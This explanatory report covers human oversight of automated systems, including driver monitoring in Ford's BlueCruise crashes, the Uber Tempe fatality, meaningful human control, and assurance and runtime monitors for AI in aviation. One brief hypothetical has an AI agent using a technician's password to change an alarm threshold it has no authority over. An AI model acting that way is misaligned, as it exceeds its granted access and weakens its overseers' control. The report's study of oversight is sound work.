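| Test of attention | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detect 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Forward look that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
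| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detect it |

The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds would have exceeded the ten-second limit unless he had looked ahead for two full seconds at some point. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that counts repeated glances and detects phones in the driver's line of sight, and that Ford add both features to its new vehicles. Even a perfect eye tracker would miss some distraction, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

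### Names, habits and crash counts

Ford sells BlueCruise as part of a package called Co-Pilot360, a name that suggests a second crew member who also watches the road. The NTSB says marketing may contribute to drivers' misunderstandings, but in its statements of probable cause for the two crashes, it blames overreliance and doesn't mention the name.

Surveys show that drivers' beliefs vary with the system they own. The NTSB describes a survey in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, questioned owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across manufacturers. Owners of all three kinds of car thought it safer to do other things with the automation on than while driving manually. Names, advertising, the cars' behavior and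 the kind of people who buy them could all contribute to the differences between manufacturers.

Partial automation is convenient, but its safety benefit is less clear. Another IIHS study found that cars with partial automation did not crash less often than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The study covered Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems. Both the IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favorably against its competitors, but good ratings don't establish a safety benefit.

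Buyers can't compare manufacturers by their reported crashes. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported to NHTSA 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars transmitted. The data from Ford's cars didn't include whether the airbags had deployed, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an internet forum two weeks after it happened. The NTSB believes that such crashes are probably underreported, so a manufacturer's count may be low only because it has a poor way of learning about them.

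Designers can also keep drivers involved through the way the car drives. The NTSB cites research on systems that share the steering with the driver. These systems center the car in its lane less precisely, and drivers notice the imperfection and stay more engaged. This illustrates Lee and See's trade-off, in which a less capable machine may be safer because people rely on it more appropriately. Shared steering works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it would remove BlueCruise's main attraction, hands-free driving.

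The alternative is to make the car more trustworthy. From September 2029, a NHTSA rule requires most new cars to have automatic braking that can avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour, even at night. Between 62 and about 90 miles per hour, the brakes must activate but don't have to prevent the collision. A driver who has seen the car stop by itself at 60 may expect the same at 75, so regulators will need to find out whether drivers watch the road less once their cars brake better.

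## Who has authority and who is responsible

When a car that steers itself hits someone, knowing whether the person or the software was in control at that moment isn't enough to decide who should answer for the crash. Ability, authority, responsibility and legal liability are easy to confuse here. Ability is what a person or machine can physically do, and authority is permission to do it. Responsibility means having to answer for what happened, including decisions made long beforehand. Legal liability is what a court can impose, such as damages or a criminal sentence.

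A machine can have the ability and authority to act while people remain responsible for the result. The hospital pain pump can stop the opioid, and the hospital has authorized it to do so without staff approval. If it stops the drug needlessly and a patient spends an hour in pain, the hospital is responsible for having chosen the pump, the manufacturer for how it works, and the nurse for whether she responded to its alarm. The F-16's collision avoidance system likewise has authority to take the controls for a few seconds, but the people who tested and approved it are responsible for the result.

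An AI agent that finds a technician's password can change an alarm threshold but has no authority to. A nurse whose pump has frozen has the authority to restart the drug but not the ability. A manager who leaves one nurse with twenty patients at night may bear much of the responsibility for a death without having broken any law. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if its managers did everything they reasonably could.

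Topcu and colleagues write that a software flaw in an autonomous system is now a potential violation of law and morality as well as a bug. Courts cannot fine or imprison software, so an assurance argument should record which people accepted each known flaw and why.

### Five conditions for meaningful human control

Someone who has to answer for a machine should be able to influence it. Meaningful human control is a person's ability to make timely, informed choices that change what the system does. According to the National Academies committee, Boardman and Butcher, who studied it for a NATO working group in 2019, concluded that a person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behavior and time to use it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do and how its surroundings will affect it.

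Each condition requires different things depending on the person's job. A monitor watches the machine and steps in when it fails. A supervisor approves each important action beforehand. A commander sets goals and limits, and the machine works out how to meet them.

| Condition | Monitor | Supervisor who approves actions | Commander who sets goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can take over without a penalty for being too cautious | Can refuse, and has a workable alternative | Can narrow the mission or call it off |
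| Ability to affect behavior | Has controls that override the machine | Can stop the action by refusing | Can redirect or recall the machine after it starts |
| Time | Can notice a problem and act before harm occurs | Can check every request, even when several arrive at once | Can change the limits when circumstances change |
| Understanding | Sees the surroundings and what the machine is doing | Sees the evidence as well as the recommendation | Knows the area and who may enter it |
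| Ability to predict | Knows when the machine is likely to fail | Knows what will follow from approval | Knows the worst the machine could do within its limits |

A person needs all five, because having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. A supervisor with an hour to study a recommendation still has no control if the machine goes ahead after she refuses it.

The supervisor's control is the easiest to overestimate, because every action has her approval on record. If she receives 120 requests an hour and needs two minutes to check each one, she can check 30 and must approve or refuse the other 90 without checking them. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports broad agreement that simply having a person approve what an AI system suggests isn't enough, especially when lives are at stake.

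Military writers often describe these jobs by their place in a "loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article that argues for meaningful human control of AI in the US Defense Department, defines a human in the loop as directly involved in a process, a human on the loop as overseeing an otherwise automated one, and a human off the loop as absent. The supervisor is therefore in the loop and the monitor is on it. The commander is harder to place, because he may make the most important decision an hour before the machine acts. The labels show a person's position, but a tester needs the five conditions to find out whether the person can do anything useful there.

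### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, whose test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Uber required her to monitor the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

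| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | It classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
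| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, could no longer steer around her, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | It sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The sensors tracked Herzberg the whole time, but whenever the software changed its label for her, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company had trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. It had therefore foreseen the hazard but had not designed the software to handle it.

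Uber said it had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme, unnecessary maneuvers. The pause was supposed to give the software time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

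The limits on braking were a problem even without the pause. The software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, but could increase its braking by only 5 meters per second squared each second. Reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5), but only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognized the emergency. In practice, Uber relied mainly on the operator for protection in a sudden emergency.

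Vasquez met some of the five conditions. She could take over at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating, so she had freedom of choice and the ability to affect the car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The car's alert left 0.2 seconds, during which the car traveled about 12 feet, so only someone who was already watching had enough time.

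Her understanding of the car was also limited. While it was moving, her tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it, but nothing warned her that the software kept changing its classification or had suppressed the brakes. She could have seen the danger through the windshield, but the display did not show that the car was failing to respond to it.

But she was not watching. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

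Boardman and Butcher's five conditions concern what a person is able to do, and none requires her to stay attentive through hours in which nothing happens. Attention tends to lapse when automation seldom fails, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Anyone assessing a monitor's control should therefore require, as a sixth condition, evidence that she will still be watching when the machine fails.

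### What Uber decided before the drive

Until the fall of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. A second person might have spotted Herzberg and would probably have noticed the television show.

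The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off when Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

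Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the company had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The companies were able to resolve the conflict between the systems. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its engineers had changed their radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority.

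Each car also had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a violation. Even with so few checks, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had good reason to expect more violations. Uber retrained nine of the operators and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

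The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, although he had no experience in doing so. This helps explain how several understandable decisions could together become dangerous. The company had turned off the Volvo's automatic braking because of the radar, limited its own software's braking because of false alarms, and removed the second operator because the tablet had made the work easier. Each decision made the company more dependent on one person's attention, and nobody with the right expertise was responsible for considering them together.

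A NATO task group has since drawn a similar lesson for military AI. According to the trade publication GovCon Exec, the group concluded that meaningful human control is part of a complex system of people and technology rather than a single feature, and that maintaining it takes continuous attention.

### The prosecution

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with methamphetamine in her blood. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, and federal law prohibits the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

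Prosecutors had already decided not to prosecute the company. The case had moved from Maricopa County, where Tempe is, to Yavapai County because Maricopa had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. In a letter dated March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Sullivan Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), but Fortune (2019) reported that she wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing program in Arizona.

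Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The Phoenix television station ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offense to a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

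### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to a machine absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The Tempe crash seems at first to be such a case. The company had designed the software, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removed the second operator and rarely reviewed its camera footage, but only the person in the driver's seat was convicted of a crime.

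However, describing Vasquez only as a crumple zone would excuse too much. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that she knew the rules prohibited using a phone while the car was moving. She also had much more control over the car than the 737 MAX pilots had over the MCAS software.

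The operator's guilt doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility, because blaming one party doesn't require blaming the other less. Uber's own disciplinary records suggest that some of its other operators would also have picked up a phone if they had been alone in the same seat, on the same familiar route, with a camera that nobody reviewed. Landsberg considered the sequence of events predictable except for its exact time and place. Replacing the operator doesn't remove the hazard if one ordinary lapse is enough to kill someone.

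Elish's idea therefore describes who was criminally punished in Tempe better than it describes what Vasquez did. Uber also faced consequences. It paid a settlement, lost its permission to test in Arizona and received detailed public criticism. It is hard to judge from a letter that gave no reasons whether Uber also deserved prosecution.

### Teams with someone in command

Shneiderman and others worry that calling a machine a teammate will obscure who is responsible. The Tempe crash shows that avoiding such language isn't enough to prevent gaps in responsibility. Uber called Vasquez a "vehicle operator" and gave her explicit duties, but no qualified person was responsible for the safety of the whole operation. This one case can't show that team language is harmless.

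Many human teams combine independent action with clear command. On a ship at night, the officer on watch can change course while the captain sleeps. If the ship runs aground, the officer answers for the steering, while the captain answers for choosing that officer, for how tired the officer was, and for the standing orders about when to wake the captain. The officer's initiative doesn't weaken the captain's responsibility, because both know in advance what each has to answer for.

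Uber's arrangements after the crash were closer to this. Two operators rode in each car with separate duties. A new camera system alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to her supervisor. Uber also renamed its operators "mission specialists", which was probably the least important change. Experienced safety managers led an independent department.

A machine could take the officer's place in such a structure, but not the captain's. It could act within limits, notify someone when it neared those limits, and record what it did. The National Academies committee supports keeping people in charge on ethical grounds, and also because people perform better when they are highly engaged. A person who is in command but has nothing to do until an emergency loses that advantage.

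### Weapons and uncrewed wingmen

The same questions arise when a machine can use force. In a 2012 directive, the US Defense Department required that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also called for adequate training and for controls that trained operators could readily understand. The committee cites the Congressional Research Service, which explained in 2020 that this wording does not require a person to control the weapon in real time, but does require broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sets limits in advance could therefore satisfy the directive without approving each shot.

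"Appropriate" leaves much to interpretation, and governments don't agree on the terms. Diggelen (2024) quotes a United Nations group of experts that agreed on the importance of the human element but wanted more clarity about the type and degree of human involvement. Wood, of the Hamburg University of Technology, describes the view that control is meaningful only if people take part in the decision directly or at least oversee it. A monitor like Vasquez could meet that standard, so it also needs a test of whether the oversight works.

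Uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany a crewed fighter are often called wingmen. The term suggests a team, but it comes from formations with a clear leader. A human wingman flies his own aircraft and warns of threats, while the leader directs the mission. A designer could divide authority similarly, letting the uncrewed aircraft keep formation, avoid collisions and search for targets, but reserving the use of weapons for the pilot.

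A pilot may not have time to make every decision reserved for him. Suppose two uncrewed aircraft each find a possible target at the same moment, each opportunity lasts 10 seconds, and the pilot needs 8 seconds to judge one. Judging both would take 16 seconds, so he has to let one pass or approve an attack without judging the target. With four aircraft, he would need 32 seconds. The safest rule is that an aircraft doesn't attack if he doesn't answer, which preserves his control but means missing some targets.

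A mission commander could avoid a rushed decision by authorizing attacks in advance, for example on any missile launcher within a marked area during the next 20 minutes. But this makes the result harder to predict. If refugees stop beside a launcher 15 minutes later, the commander's decision no longer fits the situation. The authorization should therefore last no longer than the commander's information is likely to remain valid, and the commander needs a way to withdraw it.

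If a hurried approval leads to the wrong target, the log will show the pilot's consent, and he could easily become the moral crumple zone. Investigators could judge his part more fairly if the log also recorded how many seconds he had, what his display showed, and who had decided one pilot could lead so many aircraft.

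## How to assure people and machines as one system

Before a system is used, engineers have to show that a person will have the time and information to correct the machine, and they can't show this by testing the machine alone. Uber's self-driving software could delay braking for a second because an operator was supposed to be watching the road, and no software test could have shown whether she would be. In the drone experiments, the software pilot did much worse with people than with simulated partners.

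Engineers need a separate claim, with its own evidence, about how the person and the machine work together, because testing each alone isn't enough. For example, a pilot who flies perfectly by hand may still overlook an automation error after three uneventful hours.

### Four claims about a cargo plane

Suppose software flies a small cargo plane from takeoff to landing and uses cameras to find the runway. One pilot on board monitors the software and can take over at any time. A dangerous error is one that would cause an accident if nobody corrected it, such as lining up with a taxiway instead of the runway beside it. The developers could build their assurance argument from a top claim and three supporting claims. The numbers in this example are invented.

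| Claim | What the developers assert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On approved routes, the software and the pilot together get into no more than 30 dangerous situations per million flight hours | The three claims below and the reasoning that connects them |
| Machine claim | The software makes no more than 100 dangerous errors per million hours | Simulations, flight tests, and checks that real conditions match the ones the developers tested |
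| Operator claim | The pilots can fly and land the plane by hand, even late in a shift | Duty and medical records, and regular simulator checks of manual flying |
| Interaction claim | Pilots catch at least 95 percent of the software's dangerous errors in time and seldom take over needlessly | Trials in which working pilots face staged errors after long uneventful periods, and records of takeovers in service |

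The catch rate belongs to the interaction claim because it depends on more than the pilot. The same pilot might catch 95 percent of the errors with a display that highlights the strip of pavement the software has chosen, but 60 percent with one that shows only the plane's position.

All three supporting claims can have good evidence while the top claim is false. For example, low sun may blind the cameras and the pilot at once. If the developers tested the software at noon and the pilots in a simulator without glare, both results could be accurate and still reveal little about a landing into the sunset. The developers should list the conditions that could impair both the software and the pilot, and test the two together in those conditions.

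### How many errors get through

If the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, it makes 100 in a million hours. Pilots who catch 95 percent of these errors miss 5, while pilots who catch 60 percent miss 40, eight times as many with the same software.

Pilots can also cause danger by taking over when the software is right. For example, a pilot might break off a good approach and climb into the path of another plane. Pilots who watch closely and step in early will probably take over needlessly more often. Suppose these pilots do so 2,000 times in a million hours, less watchful pilots do so 500 times, and one needless takeover in a hundred creates a dangerous situation.

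| Per million flight hours | Pilots who catch 95 percent | Pilots who catch 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors that get through | 5 | 40 |
| Dangerous situations from needless takeovers | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 45 |

Only the watchful pilots stay within the limit of 30, but their advantage has shrunk from eight times to less than two. If three needless takeovers in a hundred went wrong, the watchful pilots would be more dangerous, with a total of 65 against 55. A designer who makes the alarms more sensitive to raise the catch rate could therefore make the plane less safe.

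The pilots' catch rate of 95 percent is an average over different kinds of error, so it may not hold when the developers improve the software. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are obvious and pilots catch 99 percent of them, while 20 are subtle and pilots catch 79 percent. They miss 5 errors in total, 0.8 obvious and 4.2 subtle. If an update then removes all the obvious errors, the software makes only a fifth as many errors, but pilots still miss 4.2 because the remaining errors are hard to see. Their catch rate falls to 79 percent even though they are just as attentive as before.

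Pilots may not stay as attentive with the new software. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would have met a dangerous error about once in 12 years with the old version but would meet one only about once in 62 years with the new one, so most pilots would never meet one. If they relaxed and caught only half of the subtle errors, 10 would get through, twice as many as before the update.

The total could still fall, because pilots who trust the software more may also make fewer needless takeovers. Halving the 2,000 needless takeovers would prevent 10 dangerous situations and bring the total from 25 to 20. The developers can't tell from the software's error rate alone which effect will be larger.

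### What a team-member design adds

The developers could build the same plane as a tool or as a team member. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, made a similar distinction between cooperation and collaboration in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. In cooperation, the AI system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and the designers divide the tasks beforehand. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can change their strategy and the division of tasks as they go. EASA's example of collaboration is a descent in which the system controls the speed while the pilot controls the plane's attitude and trim without touching the throttles. A task may pass between them, but only one of them has it at a time.

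This flexibility requires more testing. If either the software or the pilot can do each of five tasks, there are 32 ways to divide the work (2^5). In each of these, any of the five tasks can pass from one to the other, so there are 160 possible handovers (32 × 5). A tool with three fixed arrangements has at most six direct changes between them. Testers could rule out many of the 160 as pointless, but they need evidence that the pilot always knows which tasks are his, particularly just after a handover.

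Assuring a team member also requires evidence about how it communicates. EASA wants a collaborating system to be able to recognize when the pilot's plan is poor, propose a better one with reasons, and act appropriately if the pilot rejects it. As with explanations, testers should count separately how many good and how many bad proposals pilots accept. They should also check what the software does after a refusal, because a busy pilot may give in to a proposal that is repeated every 20 seconds just to silence it.

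EASA also wants the system and the pilot to share an understanding of the situation, and the pilot should be able to correct the system's understanding. This could conflict with the goal of challenging a poor plan. A pilot who is convinced that the taxiway is the runway might "correct" software that had identified it properly. A useful test would give the pilot a false belief in some trials and the software a false reading in others, then record how often each error remains after they communicate, since a good team should correct both kinds.

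If the software adapts to its pilot, testers also have to cover the ways it can change. For example, if it reports less when the pilot's workload seems high, they would need to know how often its workload estimate is wrong and whether the pilot notices that it is reporting less.

The tool version does not need all this evidence, but it still needs the operator and interaction claims. The pilot still has to see what the software is doing, recognize when it is failing and regain control in time. MCAS on the 737 MAX was not meant to be a teammate, but its pilots still needed to know that it existed. EASA also wants an AI system to monitor whether its inputs stay within its approved conditions, and users to learn how to respond to its warnings. Both measures are as useful for a tool as for a team member.

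### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers can also limit the damage that an error does. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller while it operates. When the controller is about to leave a safe region, the monitor switches control to a simple backup. The controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the monitor and the backup are reliable.

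Suppose the cargo plane is taxiing at 10 meters per second toward a runway that another plane is using. With braking of 2 meters per second squared, it needs 25 meters to stop (10² ÷ (2 × 2)). The brakes take half a second to respond, which adds 5 meters, and the measured position may be off by up to 5 meters. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes 35 meters before the stop line if the software hasn't started slowing the plane by then. Engineers can check this rule for every speed and distance that matters, which they can't do for the software that interprets the camera images.

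The UK's Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) mentions safety monitors built with traditional techniques as a way to make a system depend less critically on AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration is more cautious. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) lists runtime assurance as a research topic with three open questions: whether engineers have designed the monitor's model correctly, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety.

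The taxiing example suggests an answer to the last question. The backup is safe because it only stops the plane, but the plane also has to deliver its cargo. The other two questions are harder. If the monitor and the software use the same satellite position and it is wrong by 40 meters, the monitor will fail when the software does. A plane in the air can't stop. It might climb to a safe height, as an F-16 does when its collision avoidance system takes over from the pilot, but someone then has to decide where it goes next. If the backup hands control to the pilot, the developers again need evidence that he will be ready.

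The developers also can't multiply the monitor's miss rate by the pilot's. Suppose the pilot alone would miss 5 of 100 dangerous errors, and the monitor stops 70 of the 100, all of them obvious. Of the 30 left, 10 are obvious and 20 are subtle, and the pilot will miss about 4.3 (0.1 obvious and 4.2 subtle). Multiplying the rates would predict only 1.5. The monitor has reduced the errors that get through from 5 to 4.3, because it mostly catches errors the pilot would have caught anyway. Developers would gain more from a monitor that catches the errors people miss.

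### When nobody is at the controls

A system without an operator needs no operator claim, but somebody or something still has to do the operator's work. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, addresses this problem for vehicles without a human driver. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who questioned the meaning of autonomy at the 2019 workshop, led the drafting. Under UL 4600, a developer writes a safety case, an assurance argument for the whole product, which independent assessors examine. The standard lists topics the case has to address but does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per mile.

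Drivers do more than steer and brake. They notice smoke, a soft tire or a coat caught in the door. They make children fasten their seat belts, follow a police officer's hand signals and call for help after a crash. Designers of an ordinary car can leave these duties out of the specification because a driver will handle them without instructions. The developer of a driverless taxi has to show who or what performs each duty, or why nobody needs to.

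A driver would respond to smoke without thinking, but a driverless taxi needs other ways to detect it and get passengers out. The developer could install a detector, but it may not recognize an overheating battery under the floor. Passengers could press a help button if they are awake and can find it. A remote worker could tell them to get out, but only after the taxi has stopped somewhere safe and unlocked its doors. The driver's duty now depends on a sensor, a passenger, a worker and a door lock, so the developer needs evidence about how they work together. The behavior of more people now matters, and most of them have no training.

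### Testing the pair

The most direct evidence for the cargo plane's top claim would be a long record of safe flying, but it would take too long to collect. If no dangerous situation occurs in *T* hours, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *T*. To support a limit of 30 per million hours, they would need 100,000 hours without a dangerous situation. A plane with a true rate of 25 per million hours would meet the limit but would probably have two or three dangerous situations in that time, so they would have to fly much longer.

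Staged errors give faster results. Suppose 100 working pilots each fly a four-hour simulator session with one dangerous error near the end, for a total of 400 hours. If 95 of them catch the error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 89 to 98 percent, so pilots would miss between 2 and 11 errors per million hours. With the 20 dangerous situations from needless takeovers, the total is between 22 and 31. The upper end is just over the limit, so the developers would need to test more pilots or improve the display.

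Testers should not save money by giving ten errors to each of ten pilots, because a pilot in a simulator expects another error after the first, while a pilot in service may go years without one. Even a trial with four quiet hours probably overstates the catch rate, because four hours don't reproduce years without an error.

The trial also provides little evidence about needless takeovers. At 2,000 per million hours, one happens every 500 hours on average, so the testers would expect fewer than one in the whole trial. The developers need records from regular service to support that part of the interaction claim, and simulator tests to find out how often a needless takeover goes wrong.

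The catch rate is a team-level measure, since neither the software nor the pilot has one alone. Another team-level measure is the time from the start of an error until the plane is safe again, which includes noticing, deciding and acting. After a handover, testers can freeze the simulator and ask the pilot for the plane's altitude, its next turn and which tasks are his. For a team-member design, they can count how often a message from the software changed what the pilot did, and how often it should have.

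Test pilots have long used rating scales to judge how an aircraft handles. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) points out that these scales evaluate the pilot and the machine as a team, since a rating reflects the pilot's skill, alertness and judgment as well as the aircraft. Nobody has yet developed a scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. A skilled pilot may also compensate for a bad machine and rate it well, so testers should include ordinary pilots and report the worst results as well as the average. They also can't treat the ratings as quantities. On the scale for pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections make the aircraft swing more and more, a rating twice as high doesn't mean the aircraft is twice as susceptible.

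Testers should disrupt the connection between the pilot and the software as well as each of them separately. They could freeze the display while the software keeps flying, delay the software's messages by ten seconds, or have a controller change the runway in the middle of a handover. They could also add low sun, which affects both the pilot and the software, or replace the pilot halfway through the flight with one who hasn't seen what happened earlier. Each disturbance should be something that could happen in service, and some should occur together, because a team that copes with a late runway change and a frozen display separately may not cope with both at once.

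Testers should record how far performance drops and how long it takes to recover. A pilot who misses one message and regains control of the situation in 20 seconds may be safer than one who notices everything but needs three minutes to decide what to do.

### When to retest after an update

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It expects developers to assure the safety of every new version of a learned system, and recognizes that this limits how often they can release one. It considers learning systems a research topic. EASA takes much the same position. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that its current proposal does not permit learning during certified operations, and that developers must introduce updates through controlled, documented changes.

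These rules ensure that someone retests the machine, but developers also have to decide when to retest the pilots and the interaction.

| Change | Retest the software? | Retest the pilots? | Retest them together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code with the same outputs | Yes, to confirm that the outputs are the same | No | Only if alerts now arrive at a different time |
| Better runway detection, same display | Yes | No, but explain the change | Yes, because different errors remain |
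| New alarm sounds or screen layout | Yes, the alarm and display functions | Yes, after training | Yes |
| Longer shifts, same software | No | Yes | Yes |
| New airport, same software | Yes, in the new surroundings | Yes, on local hazards | Yes |

Better runway detection changes the mix of errors, as in the earlier example where the obvious errors disappeared, so the pilot's old rate of catching errors no longer applies. This is the easiest case to get wrong, because nothing the pilot sees changes and every measurement of the software improves. Longer shifts are also easy to overlook, because they don't trigger a review that starts only when the software changes.

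Repeating the full trial with 100 pilots for every update would discourage developers from fixing small faults. They could first run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights and list every case where the two behave differently. If no difference affects what pilots see, when they must act or which errors remain, a test of the software alone is probably enough. Otherwise, developers can stage the listed cases for a smaller group of pilots and repeat the full trial if the catch rate seems to have changed.

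Records from service would show whether these decisions were right. EASA's concept paper calls for enough data to reconstruct how the AI system and the user interacted before an accident, and to identify when their communication or cooperation had deteriorated. This may mean recording voices, or images of what people do at their workstations. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that nobody should use pilots' data to punish them. Safety engineers also have reason to agree, because pilots who fear punishment for taking over needlessly may hesitate when they need to take over.

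### The FAA's tool and EASA's team

The two regulators use different language. One principle in the FAA's 2024 roadmap is to avoid personifying AI and treat it as an algorithm or computer. AI can perform autopilot functions, but the FAA rules out calling it a copilot or crew member. The main reason is that responsibility could become ambiguous if people thought of the AI as someone who can be held to account. The FAA also wants pilots to understand that they can't reason or negotiate with an AI system as they could with a human colleague.

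EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) divides AI into three levels: assistance to people, human-AI teaming and advanced automation. Teaming covers both cooperation and collaboration, and EASA lists shared operational authority among the challenges it still has to manage. But EASA is wary of personifying AI. In the concept paper, it writes that AI systems have a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, and it uses "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading.

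EASA has since moved from plans to proposed rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to help prepare for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

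The FAA's progress is harder to follow. It planned to issue draft policies in late 2024 and a paper on settled policy in early 2026. Meanwhile, it has been working out requirements with individual applicants. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, although a final policy would not appear there. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in a US government transportation library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

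The difference in vocabulary has little effect on the machine claim. Both regulators want trained models to stay fixed in service and want more evidence where a failure would do more harm. They also intend to draw on the work of the same industry committee, which is writing SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a standard for machine learning in aviation.

EASA and the FAA also take similar approaches to simple assistance. AVweb describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker says the pilot still makes the decisions. EASA would probably classify it as assistance, and considers its existing cockpit design rules a valid starting point for that category. The FAA would treat it as a tool and apply existing human factors rules, unless the AI introduced risks that other automation doesn't have. Under either regulator,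 the maker would need to show that crews understand what the system displays and can recognize when it is wrong.

The requirements begin to differ when the machine is meant to collaborate.

| Evidence | FAA roadmap (2024) | EASA concept paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a trained model | Safety assurance for each version | Covers only models that are fixed at approval |
| Pilot's use of the system | Existing human factors rules, with additions for new risks from AI | Existing cockpit rules for assistance, with further objectives for teaming |
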